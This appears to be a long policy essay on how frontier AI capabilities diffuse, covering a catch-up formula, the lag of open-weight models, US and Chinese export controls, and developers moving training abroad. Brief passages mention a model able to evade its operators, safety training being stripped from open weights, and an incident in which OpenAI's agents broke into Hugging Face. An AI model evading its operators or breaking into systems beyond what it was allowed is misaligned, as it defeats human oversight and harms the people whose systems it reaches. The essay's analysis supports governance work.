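Developers outside the leading group can reach the leaders' earlier capabilities for less money. This is partly because hardware becomes cheaper and partly because algorithmic efficiency improves, so that training a model to the same performance takes less computing power. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), both helped cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Computing for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to have matched the model for a tenth of the price.

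A follower can also learn from a leader's model. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. If the answers include worked steps, the new model can learn those too. This is cheap because the leader has already paid to find out how to produce good answers. But distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, so a developer that relied on it alone could follow the frontier closely but would have trouble passing it. The leader can limit suspicious accounts or hide the worked steps, though a copyist who spreads the questions over many accounts may look like ordinary customers. The sociologist Yingyi Ma wrote in May 2026 that the White House was focused on distillation and chip controls, according to the Maxwell School's *Yingyi Ma Cited in TIME Article on the Trump-Xi Summit and AI*.

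Developers can also improve a model after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. They can train it on problems with checkable answers, give it tools, or let it reason longer before it answers. Caputo argues that if such methods replaced larger pretraining runs as the main source of progress, many more companies would produce frontier models, and laws that cover only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would miss some of them. He made this argument in early 2025, when leading developers had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large pretraining runs.

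Since then the leaders have kept buying hardware. Carnegie expects America's largest technology companies to spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. This suggests that scale still matters despite the newer methods, but it does not refute Caputo, because longer reasoning and further training also need a lot of computing power. Poleg's figures cannot settle the matter because they weight each model by the computing power used to train it, so a small developer that achieved a great deal after pretraining would hardly appear in them.

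### A formula for catching up

A simple model gives an idea of how long diffusion takes. Suppose that a frontier developer trains a model today with an amount of computing power C, and that a smaller actor can afford only C/k. If efficiency grows g-fold a year, then after t years the smaller actor's C/k does as much as (C/k) × g^t would do today. The actor can match today's frontier model when

(C/k) × g^t = C, and so g^t = k.

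Taking logarithms gives the catch-up time:

t = ln k / ln g.

| Smaller actor's share of the frontier's computing power | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| 1/100 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| 1/1,000 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |

The value g = 3 has the most support. The wiki page *Compute & Hardware*, which relays Epoch AI's research on language models, states that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, or grows 2.8-fold a year. The 95 percent confidence interval for the doubling time is wide, from 5 to 14 months. Across that range, efficiency gains would take about 4 to 12 years to make up for having a thousandth of the frontier's computing power.

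Cheaper hardware increases g for an actor with a fixed budget. Pilz, Heim and Brown cite research that the computing power per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. If that continues, hardware and algorithmic progress together make g about 4, and the thousandfold gap closes in five years. At the fast end of the interval for algorithms, g is about 7.5, so g = 6 is high but compatible with these estimates. The examples of falling prices fit the lower values. The cost of ImageNet training fell by a factor of about 3.8 each year, and the Mosaic claim implies a factor of 3.2. Ball expects a capability to cost a tenth as much within a year. If that applies to training, g would be 10 and the gap would close in three years.

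The two highest values are well outside the interval. At g = 16 efficiency doubles every three months, and at g = 60 about every two. They are stress tests for a world in which distillation and improvements after pretraining account for much of the efficiency gain. Even at g = 60, the thousandfold gap takes 1.7 years to close, because the time depends on the logarithm of g.

The formula leaves out several things, and some of them matter more than the choice of g:

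- The smaller actor's computing power may grow for other reasons than efficiency. If it grows h-fold a year, the denominator becomes ln g + ln h. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. An actor that expanded at that rate would need 3.4 years at g = 3, where the table gives 6.3.
- Leaders keep many of their methods secret, so g may be lower for everyone else. OpenAI published the details of GPT-2 in 2019 and almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Such methods then spread through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs.
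- Training also requires good data and engineers who can run thousands of chips together.
- Some dangerous models don't need frontier computing power at all. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing power of GPT-3. Similar tools could help someone to design a biological weapon.
- If somebody steals or publishes a model's parameters, the catch-up time is zero for anyone who can run it.

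China provides a rough check on the formula. With a seventh of the American computing power and g = 3, the formula gives a delay of 1.8 years. But according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), open-weight models, which include most Chinese models, have trailed the best closed models by only four months since January 2026. The comparison is imperfect, since a country's total stock of chips is a poor guide to the size of its largest training run. Chinese developers also have skilled researchers and can learn from American models. Still, the formula probably overstates the delay for a strong follower, and it may understate the delay for a small company with few experts.

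### Why the leaders can stay ahead

All this concerns the time to match a fixed model. By then the leaders will have built a better one. Pilz, Heim and Brown use this to explain why diffusion need not end concentration. In their model, a developer invests i dollars, hardware converts the dollars into operations, and algorithms convert the operations into performance:

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Both functions improve over time, so the same performance costs less and the same investment buys more performance. They call these the access effect and the performance effect. They imagine a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, all with constant budgets, and some "Capability X" that requires a certain performance. As efficiency improves, the large investor gets X first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual gets it, the other two have already reached higher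 performance. If X is dangerous, the large investor is also the first to encounter the danger.

The catch-up formula leads to the same conclusion. Efficiency gains multiply everyone's effective computing power by g^t, so an actor with a thousandth of the leader's power still has a thousandth of it. If the leader expands its hardware 2.5-fold in a year and the other actor buys none, the gap grows from 1,000-fold to 2,500-fold.

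Leading developers have scaled up training quickly. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, more than twenty times as much as GPT-3 three years earlier. Revenue helps pay for further scaling, and Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers outside the United States and China mostly have even less to reinvest.

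Both effects appear in the recent record. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and by mid-2025 more than 30 models had reached that scale. Larger budgets account for much of this increase. The leaders built larger and better models over the same period, which is consistent with the performance effect.

The lead can still shrink. Pilz, Heim and Brown note that performance sometimes has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, after which extra investment gained the leaders almost nothing and everyone else caught up. Returns may also diminish without a clear ceiling. Belfield says his own proposals would make much less sense if algorithms improved greatly or if developers learned to spread a training run over many sites. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues think a shortage of electricity may push developers towards distributed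 training. That would make a large run harder to detect, though each company would still need to obtain the chips.

### Dangers that stay at the frontier and dangers that spread

How much protection the leaders' advantage gives depends on the danger. Some harms depend on being ahead of others. A share-trading algorithm makes its extra profit by being faster than its rivals, and loses this advantage when they catch up. A state that hopes to defeat another's defences with AI needs to be better than the defender. A small company that reaches last year's level adds little to dangers of this kind, so control over the leaders deals with most of the problem. If the leaders remain American and Chinese, premise 1 holds for these dangers even as older capabilities spread.

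Other dangers arise once a model reaches a fixed level of capability. A model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon can still do so after better models exist. A better model may help to design vaccines or detect an outbreak, but Pilz, Heim and Brown doubt that this will always be enough. They write that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker one. The time the two governments have to prepare for such dangers starts when the capability first appears in a leading model and ends when it reaches models elsewhere.

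Cyberattacks belong partly to each group. A leading developer can use its newest model to find software weaknesses before criminals with older models do, but this protects only those who install the fixes. A hospital running ten-year-old software in a third country remains exposed to an attack that American banks can already stop.

It is harder to say whether national control would be enough to prevent loss of control. A model that can evade its operators would probably appear first at a leading developer, where the two governments could act. Later developers might reproduce the capability without the methods for containing it, and each would then pose the same danger. A leading developer's better model might help contain these later models, but nobody knows whether it would.

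For dangers with a fixed threshold, the formula can test the weaker claim that national control is enough for the next two years. Within that time, any actor with more than 1/g² of the frontier's computing power can match today's models. At g = 3, the minimum share is 1/9, which probably excludes nearly every company outside the United States and China, if no one takes a shortcut through distillation or theft. At g = 6 it is 1/36, and at g = 16 it is 1/256, which many more companies and governments could afford.

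The US and Chinese governments can use the interval only if their developers notice the danger in time. If a developer finds a dangerous capability six months after release, six months of the interval have already passed. Pilz, Heim and Brown warn that some capabilities may become apparent only after a model is widely available. They want governments to require thorough testing by large developers, share the results, and prepare early to restrict capabilities that favour attackers.

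## Open-weight models and the last point of control

Premise 2 is that the United States and China can keep finished systems under their control. This is plausible for a closed model, which people can use only through a service that the developer runs or approves. It is much less plausible for an open-weight model, because the developer publishes its weights, the trained parameters that determine its answers. Anyone with enough computing power can then run and alter the model. Theft of a closed model's weights could have the same result, but publication is legal and far more common.

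### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers. The order was crude, but it worked because Anthropic controlled access to the models.

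If Anthropic had already published the weights, the order would have achieved almost nothing. Anthropic could have deleted the files from its site, but other people would have kept copies and passed them on. It could not have seen who was running the models or why, because a copy on a private computer need not send reports to Anthropic. It also could not have banned abusive users, because they would no longer have needed an account.

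The safeguards inside the models would have given little protection either. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can often undo this training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK government's AI Security Institute. When the institute tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, but this hardly hindered the testers.

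The host state loses control at the same moment, because it acts mainly through the developer. It may still meet two of Leveson's four conditions, having a goal and a good model of the process, but it can no longer observe or affect most uses. It can prosecute criminal users it catches, though they may live under another government. The decision to publish is therefore the last control action that covers every copy, and a government that wants tests, changes to the model or a delay must demand them before then. It can lift a mistaken block on a harmless model a month later, but it cannot take back a dangerous model once it is published.

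Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, used this last opportunity in August 2026. It held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using their models best at exploiting security flaws, and can keep that requirement indefinitely.

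### How far open models trail closed ones

If open models were many years behind, publication would matter less, because the world would have had time to prepare for what they can do. Researchers measure the delay by comparing dates. Suppose that an open model comes out on date D with a certain test score, and that the first closed model to reach that score came out on date T. Then

lag = D − T.

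For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported an average lag of four months, or eight points on this index. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and seven points, but the difference is too small to show a trend.

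The individual scores are imprecise. Epoch AI's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which would put it anywhere from slightly below GPT-5 (August 2025) to slightly above GPT-5.5 (April 2026). A public index may also miss closed models that developers reserve for selected partners, in which case the true lag is longer. The lag also does not measure how much the leading models have improved in the meantime. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 took 3.4 months to match a closed model's score of 51 on another index, by which time the best closed model had 60.

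In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as well as one from five months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, ten times each. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it, while V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier when it was released.

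AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it had only a few of them. They also lacked the active defenders found in a well-protected real network. AISI may have slightly underestimated the open models, since it did not tune its set-up to get the most out of them. It also warns that the result cannot be used to predict when open models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models that brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen.

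In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cyber index, was six to seven months behind. The two organisations use different tests, so their figures can't show whether the gap is still narrowing, but both put the lag at well under a year.

### Who decides on release

The best-known open models of 2026 are mostly Chinese.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Home state | Release |
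|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | August 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | China | July 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | China | April 2026 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google DeepMind | United States, through its parent company | April 2026 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | United States | August 2025 |

The American models in the table are much smaller than Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The Transpacifica newsletter article *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* states that Chinese developers supply practically all of the world's up-to-date open language models.

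This concentration supports the argument for national control. The two host states could in principle decide on the release of almost every strong open model, and China could decide on most of them alone. But a state that restricts its own developers gains little if another state's developers publish the same capability. Let t be the date on which developers in a given state first publish it. The whole world then has the capability from

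T = min(t_US, t_China, t_third),

where t_third is the earliest date in any third state. If Washington forbids a release but a Chinese company was going to publish first anyway, T does not change. If Beijing forbids the Chinese release, T moves back only to the next date in line. At present Chinese restraint would gain the most time, since American open models are weaker.

Five weeks after the Commerce Department's order on Fable 5, Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Within a day it had overtaken Fable 5 on a leaderboard for one kind of programming, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). But The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that Kimi K3 was far behind the leading Western models in cybersecurity tests, so American restrictions on closed models still gained some time on hacking.

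Companies outside the United States and China can also release models. Mistral in France publishes weights, although it is some way behind the leaders. Other developers can build on an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model at its launch in March 2026, is built on DeepSeek V3, and that Singapore's flagship model is built on Alibaba's Qwen. Beijing cannot recall the weights these developers already have, but it could stop them from getting better ones.

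A closed model's abilities may also reach an open one through distillation. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had disrupted unauthorised distillation attempts by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Moonshot had denied that Kimi K3's improvements came from distillation. If such attempts succeed, an American decision to keep a model closed provides less protection than it seems to.

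Premise 2 is therefore false for models that are already public. It can still be true for future models if both governments stop every dangerous release and no developer in a third state publishes an equivalent. The two governments could agree on which capabilities nobody should publish, and that agreement might be enough as long as third states remain behind.

### What Washington and Beijing allow

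In November 2025, the legal scholar Werbach still saw both governments converging on support for open weights (*U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, 2025). The US government has largely kept to that position. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary programme in which developers submit advanced models for government review before release. In August the White House excluded open models from it "at least for now", according to CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026). The exemption is strange because nobody can switch off an open model once it is released, whereas developers could still switch off the models that the government does review.

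American officials disagree about how to treat open models. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, in The Straits Times, reports that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said the administration wanted to support American open models, while others considered restrictions. By mid-October Washington had not put the Chinese developers on its trade blacklist, the Entity List. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, describes a narrower response that includes American companies' own defences against distillation and bans on government purchases. A purchasing ban can keep a model out of US government offices, but it doesn't stop a criminal from using a copy.

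Beijing has moved further towards controlling releases. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, though he also warned about AI's advance in the same speech. On 16 October two Chinese ministries proposed new export controls, which Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains in detail. Developers would need a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

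- The developer trained it with at least 10^26 FLOP.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, as Kimi K3 does.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities.

Foreigners could still use such models through websites and apps. The draft exempts technology that is already public, for instance through open-source release, and the ministries also mention "automatic authorization" for open-source technologies. If officials approve every open release automatically, Beijing will supervise a private transfer to one foreign company more strictly than publication to the world. If they can refuse, Beijing will have a real last point of control before release.

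The rules were still a draft in late November, but since 16 October exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies. DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed this registration for open releases, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

Chinese developers have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models before release. An analyst they quote thinks Beijing increasingly sees such abilities as strategic assets. If he is right, Beijing may hold back some models to keep an advantage and allow the release of others that mainly endanger foreigners.

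### The case for openness

A government that blocked all open releases would also lose benefits. Outside researchers can examine an open model directly, and AISI does some safety research that requires access to weights. Users can keep their data on their own computers, and the developer cannot later change or withdraw the model they rely on. Tech Policy Press adds that open models promote competition, because smaller companies can adapt them to specialised uses.

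Access to open models matters most to countries and institutions that cannot afford to train a leading model. Just Security argues that most governments and universities will never have the resources to train one, and that many cannot afford to depend entirely on expensive closed systems. They can instead adapt an open model to their own languages and laws. Just Security also argues that American restrictions on open models would mainly drive these users towards Chinese ones. Other countries therefore have an interest in both open release and safety, and the United States and China might neglect either interest if they made the decisions for them.

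Open models can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can protect against millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated and opposes the open release of dangerous capabilities.

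These benefits are a good reason to have open models, but not to publish every model without checking it first. Tech Policy Press opposes bans on open models but supports giving them the same risk review as closed ones. Most of the benefits would remain if developers tested models for a few weeks before release, and many would remain if they withheld only the most dangerous ones.

### Whether scarce computing power limits the danger

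Published weights are of little use to people who cannot run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need 18 chips. An ordinary home computer could not run the model, but a company, a university or a well-funded criminal group could rent that many chips.

Smaller models need far less hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that fit on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year or less. Open-weight models are also cheap to use. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long run on its simulated networks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models.

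Computing power limits how many copies of a model someone can run at once, and so how many targets an attacker can work on. But this limit gives little protection when a single copy is enough, as it might be for someone who wants help with a biological weapon.

National control constrains the training of new models more than the use of models already released. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of large amounts of advanced computing power in data centres abroad. VOA, citing a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 may slip from November to early 2027 or later. Moonshot now releases a major model about every six months, and a person familiar with its operations said that the interval could grow to over a year if it lost access to all data centres abroad. The United States may be able to delay the next open models, but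 the rule cannot affect copies of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 that people already have.

### How much time defenders gain

Another reply is that the lag gives defenders a head start, because they can search for weaknesses with the newest closed models. This has worked at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Anthropic reports that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in Firefox in two weeks, and that Mozilla sent the fixes to hundreds of millions of users. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla had access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 and fixed 423 security bugs that month, about as many as in the previous 14 months.

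A repair can show attackers where the flaw was, which endangers everyone who has not yet installed it. Anthropic's researchers gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox repairs, and it built working attacks from eight of them. An open model can now do this too. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox repairs into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published these repairs in Firefox's code but had not yet delivered them to users.

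Defenders therefore have less time than the lag suggests. Within perhaps four to seven months, they must get access to the closed model, find the flaws, write the fixes and persuade everyone to install them. A browser that updates itself can meet that deadline, but a hospital that updates its software once a year probably cannot. A hospital outside the United States may also have no access to the closed models that American companies reserve for selected partners.

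The head start helps less against biological dangers, for which there is no equivalent of a software update. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November 2026 that the biological abilities of models would soon be enough to do real harm. A health system would have trouble developing and distributing a new vaccine in four to seven months, even if it knew which disease to expect.

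## Relocation of developers and computing power

Premise 3 is that developers cannot escape control by moving to another country. Developers seldom move whole companies abroad, but they do move parts of them. A Chinese developer can keep its offices in Beijing and train a model in Malaysia, and an American developer can register a company in Dublin without moving any chips. The effect on control depends on which part moves and what the host state can still act on.

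### What can move

The times in this table are rough estimates.

| What moves | Time needed | Main cost | What the old host state can still act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Weeks to months | Taxes, lawyers, consent of investors | Staff, data centres and customers that stay behind |
| Staff | Months to a year or more | Visas, higher pay, people who refuse to go | Anyone who stays or comes back to visit |
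| Data centres | Years, or less if a finished one is for sale | Billions of dollars, a new electricity supply | The supply of chips, if their export needs a licence |
| One training run | Days to weeks, if someone has capacity to rent | Rent, and a greater risk of theft | The company itself |
| Serving of users | Hours to weeks | Slower service from abroad, or lost revenue if the company withdraws | Access to the home market |

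Data centres are the slowest part to move, but a country with spare electricity can become a significant site within a few years. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of capacity over a few years. Meta had roughly that much worldwide at the start of 2024.

A training run is much easier to move than a developer's whole business, because the developer only has to send code and data over a network and copy the finished weights back. A frontier developer could move its next training run well within two years, though probably not the whole business. Premise 3 therefore matters even to the claim that national control is enough for the next two years.

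The weights can also stay abroad after the run. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule included a general export control on the weights of certain AI models, but the United States never enforced that control and formally removed it in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Commerce Department can still demand a licence for a particular model, as it did with Anthropic's in June. China, by contrast, has drafted a licence requirement for exporting the weights of large models.

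### When a developer would move

Let S be what the developer would save under lighter rules, M the cost of moving, and L the value of the chips, capital and markets it would lose by leaving. A developer that cares only about money moves when

S > M + L.

Suppose a host state requires a long period of testing before each release. The numbers in this example are invented and cover five years.

| Item | Invented value |
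|---|---|
| S: revenue no longer lost to delays | $20 billion |
| M: new data centres, broken leases, departing staff | $13 billion |
| L: chips the host state would withhold | $15 billion |
| L: investors who would have to sell | $3 billion |
| L: customers in the home market | $12 billion |

The developer would gain $20 billion by leaving. Moving would cost it $13 billion (M), and the host state could impose a further $30 billion in losses after it left (L). These add up to $43 billion, which is more than the gain, so the developer stays. Without L it would leave, so in this example the host state must be able to punish the developer after it leaves to keep it from going.

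The developer may doubt that the state would do so. If it thinks the state will carry out the full punishment with probability p, it moves when S > M + pL. With these numbers, it moves if p is below 7/30, or about 23 percent. A government that often announces export rules and then suspends them may therefore find it harder to keep its developers.

A company has a stronger incentive to move a single training run abroad than to relocate entirely. Suppose the testing rule applies only to models trained on the state's territory, avoiding it once saves $3 billion, and renting computing power abroad costs an extra $1 billion. The company gains $2 billion, because it stays where it is and loses no chips, investors or customers. The state can eliminate this gain by applying the rule to its companies wherever they train.

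M is also small for a company that has built little so far. A few researchers who plan to start a new developer can choose a country before they buy any chips, and the state they leave may hardly notice.

### A game between governments and companies

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, treat these choices as a game in which governments and technology companies respond to each other. They begin with a single government that ignores what other governments do:

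1. The government decides whether to regulate what companies do on its territory.
2. The companies comply, withdraw from the market or evade the rules. To evade them, a company moves an activity to a country with lighter rules and still hopes to serve its customers in the first country.
3. The government tolerates the evasion or extends its rules to activities abroad.

The players can repeat these steps until they settle into one of four outcomes: no regulation, products that comply, a mixture of compliance and evasion, or withdrawal.

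Google evaded EU copyright law with Google Books. It scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the "fair use" defence against copyright claims, and then let Europeans search them. EU copyright law did not cover the scanning because it took place outside the EU. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unclear whether EU copyright law covers training done elsewhere, so companies have a reason to train outside the EU.

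The US Congress closed a similar gap in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, after a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe. The act obliges American companies to hand over data under a warrant wherever it is stored. Lancieri and his co-authors think evasion is fairly rare, partly because companies expect governments to close such gaps.

The game becomes harder for governments when there are several of them. A company that moves can share its gains with the new host through jobs and exports, which gives that country a reason to keep its rules light. Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, while other EU countries bore some of the costs. Governments may also compete for the lead in a technology. The game then has four possible outcomes worldwide:

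| Outcome | When it arises | Example | Consequence for premise 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Adapting products is cheap, and governments accept some evasion | Consumer protection | Some developers can escape |
| International harmonisation | Differences are costly, and governments can bridge them | Competition law | A developer gains little by moving between members |
| Unilateral imposition (the "Brussels effect") | One large market is strict, and companies prefer a single product for the world | Apple's switch to USB-C sockets on iPhones | The strict state's rules follow the product |
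| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Rules on online content | A developer may have to choose which bloc to belong to |

Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmentation over AI, with occasional bursts of cooperation, because governments increasingly treat it as a matter of national security. They doubt that countries will broadly harmonise their rules unless they agree that AI threatens humanity. This forecast rests on their reading of recent policy, since their game does not assign values to the outcomes and so cannot show how likely each one is. They also expected access to data to become a greater obstacle than access to chips, but American controls still focused mainly on chips at the end of 2026.

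### OpenAI's threat to leave the EU

In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said in London that his company would try to comply but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Within days he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

Altman was threatening to withdraw a service, and OpenAI's headquarters would have stayed in San Francisco. Withdrawal would have been quick and technically easy, but OpenAI would have lost its European customers, which made the threat hard to believe. The EU later adopted duties for general-purpose models. The threat may still have influenced those duties, since nobody knows what they would have been without it.

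Other companies have actually held products back. According to Lancieri and colleagues, Apple and Meta chose not to release their then-latest AI models in Europe and blamed unpredictable regulation. Europeans went without the models, but the companies could keep developing them elsewhere. A state where AI is sold but not developed cannot stop a developer from building a dangerous product, though it can keep that product from its own users.

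A host state has more power over a developer than other states do, but it also has more to lose if the developer leaves. Lancieri and colleagues report that American technology companies used the innovation race as an argument when they pressed California's governor to veto an AI safety bill in 2024. The pressure succeeded without any of them having to move, so premise 3 can be false even if no developer relocates.

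### Manus and the reach of Beijing

Manus, a start-up founded in China, makes AI agents. After becoming well known in 2025, it moved its operations to Singapore, cut its Chinese team to a technical core and stopped serving users in China, according to "AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations", an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. On 29 December 2025, Meta announced that it would buy the company for a reported $2 billion.

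The move had caused no apparent trouble. But within ten days of the sale, Beijing was looking into whether the sale broke Chinese law, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing’s long arm hangs over Meta-Manus deal*. On 27 April 2026 China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, announced an order to undo the purchase. Beijing also reportedly restricted foreign travel by two of the founders.

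In August, Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reported that Tencent and other original shareholders had bought Manus back from Meta. Manus announced on 1 September that it was independent again. The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that it had considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. In October it was still based in Singapore but was also hiring people to develop products for China. Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* reported that it had just raised more than $500 million from investors led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. The two founders had by then appeared at a company event in Singapore.

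A Chinese order therefore undid an American company's purchase of a company in Singapore. This is good evidence that moving its legal seat doesn't free a developer from its old host state's control while its founders and investors still have ties there. In *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*, Small (2026) writes that the decision alarmed founders and investors who had hoped to avoid interference from both Beijing and Washington through "Singapore-washing".

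But the Manus case is weaker evidence that Beijing would stop companies from leaving to avoid safety rules. Beijing acted to keep valuable technology from a rival, and it might try less hard to pursue a company that had left to avoid a testing requirement. Manus is also not a frontier developer, since it builds its agents largely on other companies' models. The punishment may not have cost Manus much, because press reports later put its value at $4 billion, twice Meta's price. Other founders may decide to stay in China, or to leave before they have anything Beijing wants to keep.

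### Chinese training runs abroad

Chinese developers have moved training runs abroad on a large scale, mainly to use American chips that they cannot legally buy. In October 2023 the United States prohibited exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not expressly mention renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and Chinese companies rented computing power there.

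Estimates differ on how much of China's AI computing power is rented abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected the share to be about 24 percent at the end of 2026, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. About three-quarters of the rented capacity was in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the share at roughly a fifth in November, although its April estimate was more than a third. It estimates that rented chips still provide about a third of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced models, because they are in larger clusters than Chinese-made chips.

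The US rule of November 2026 tries to stop this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, now requires a licence for advanced chips that will go to a data centre abroad if it gives Chinese companies more than a certain amount of computing power. The limit equals only about 760 H100 chips, and linked data centres count as one. Several provisions make the rule hard to avoid:

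- It can apply to chips that are already in place. If an operator in Malaysia switches its chips from local customers to a Chinese developer, it may need a new licence, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).
- Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the limit must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue.
- A Chinese company cannot simply pay someone else to do the training. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also covers remote access for training models that others then provide to Chinese companies.
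- Any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil needs a licence, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the sale.

According to ChinaTalk, the rule does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese developer could still rent computing power in Virginia. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had previously advised that selling computing power is not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule already prohibited the practice. A data-centre operator that challenged the rule in court could cite the earlier advice.

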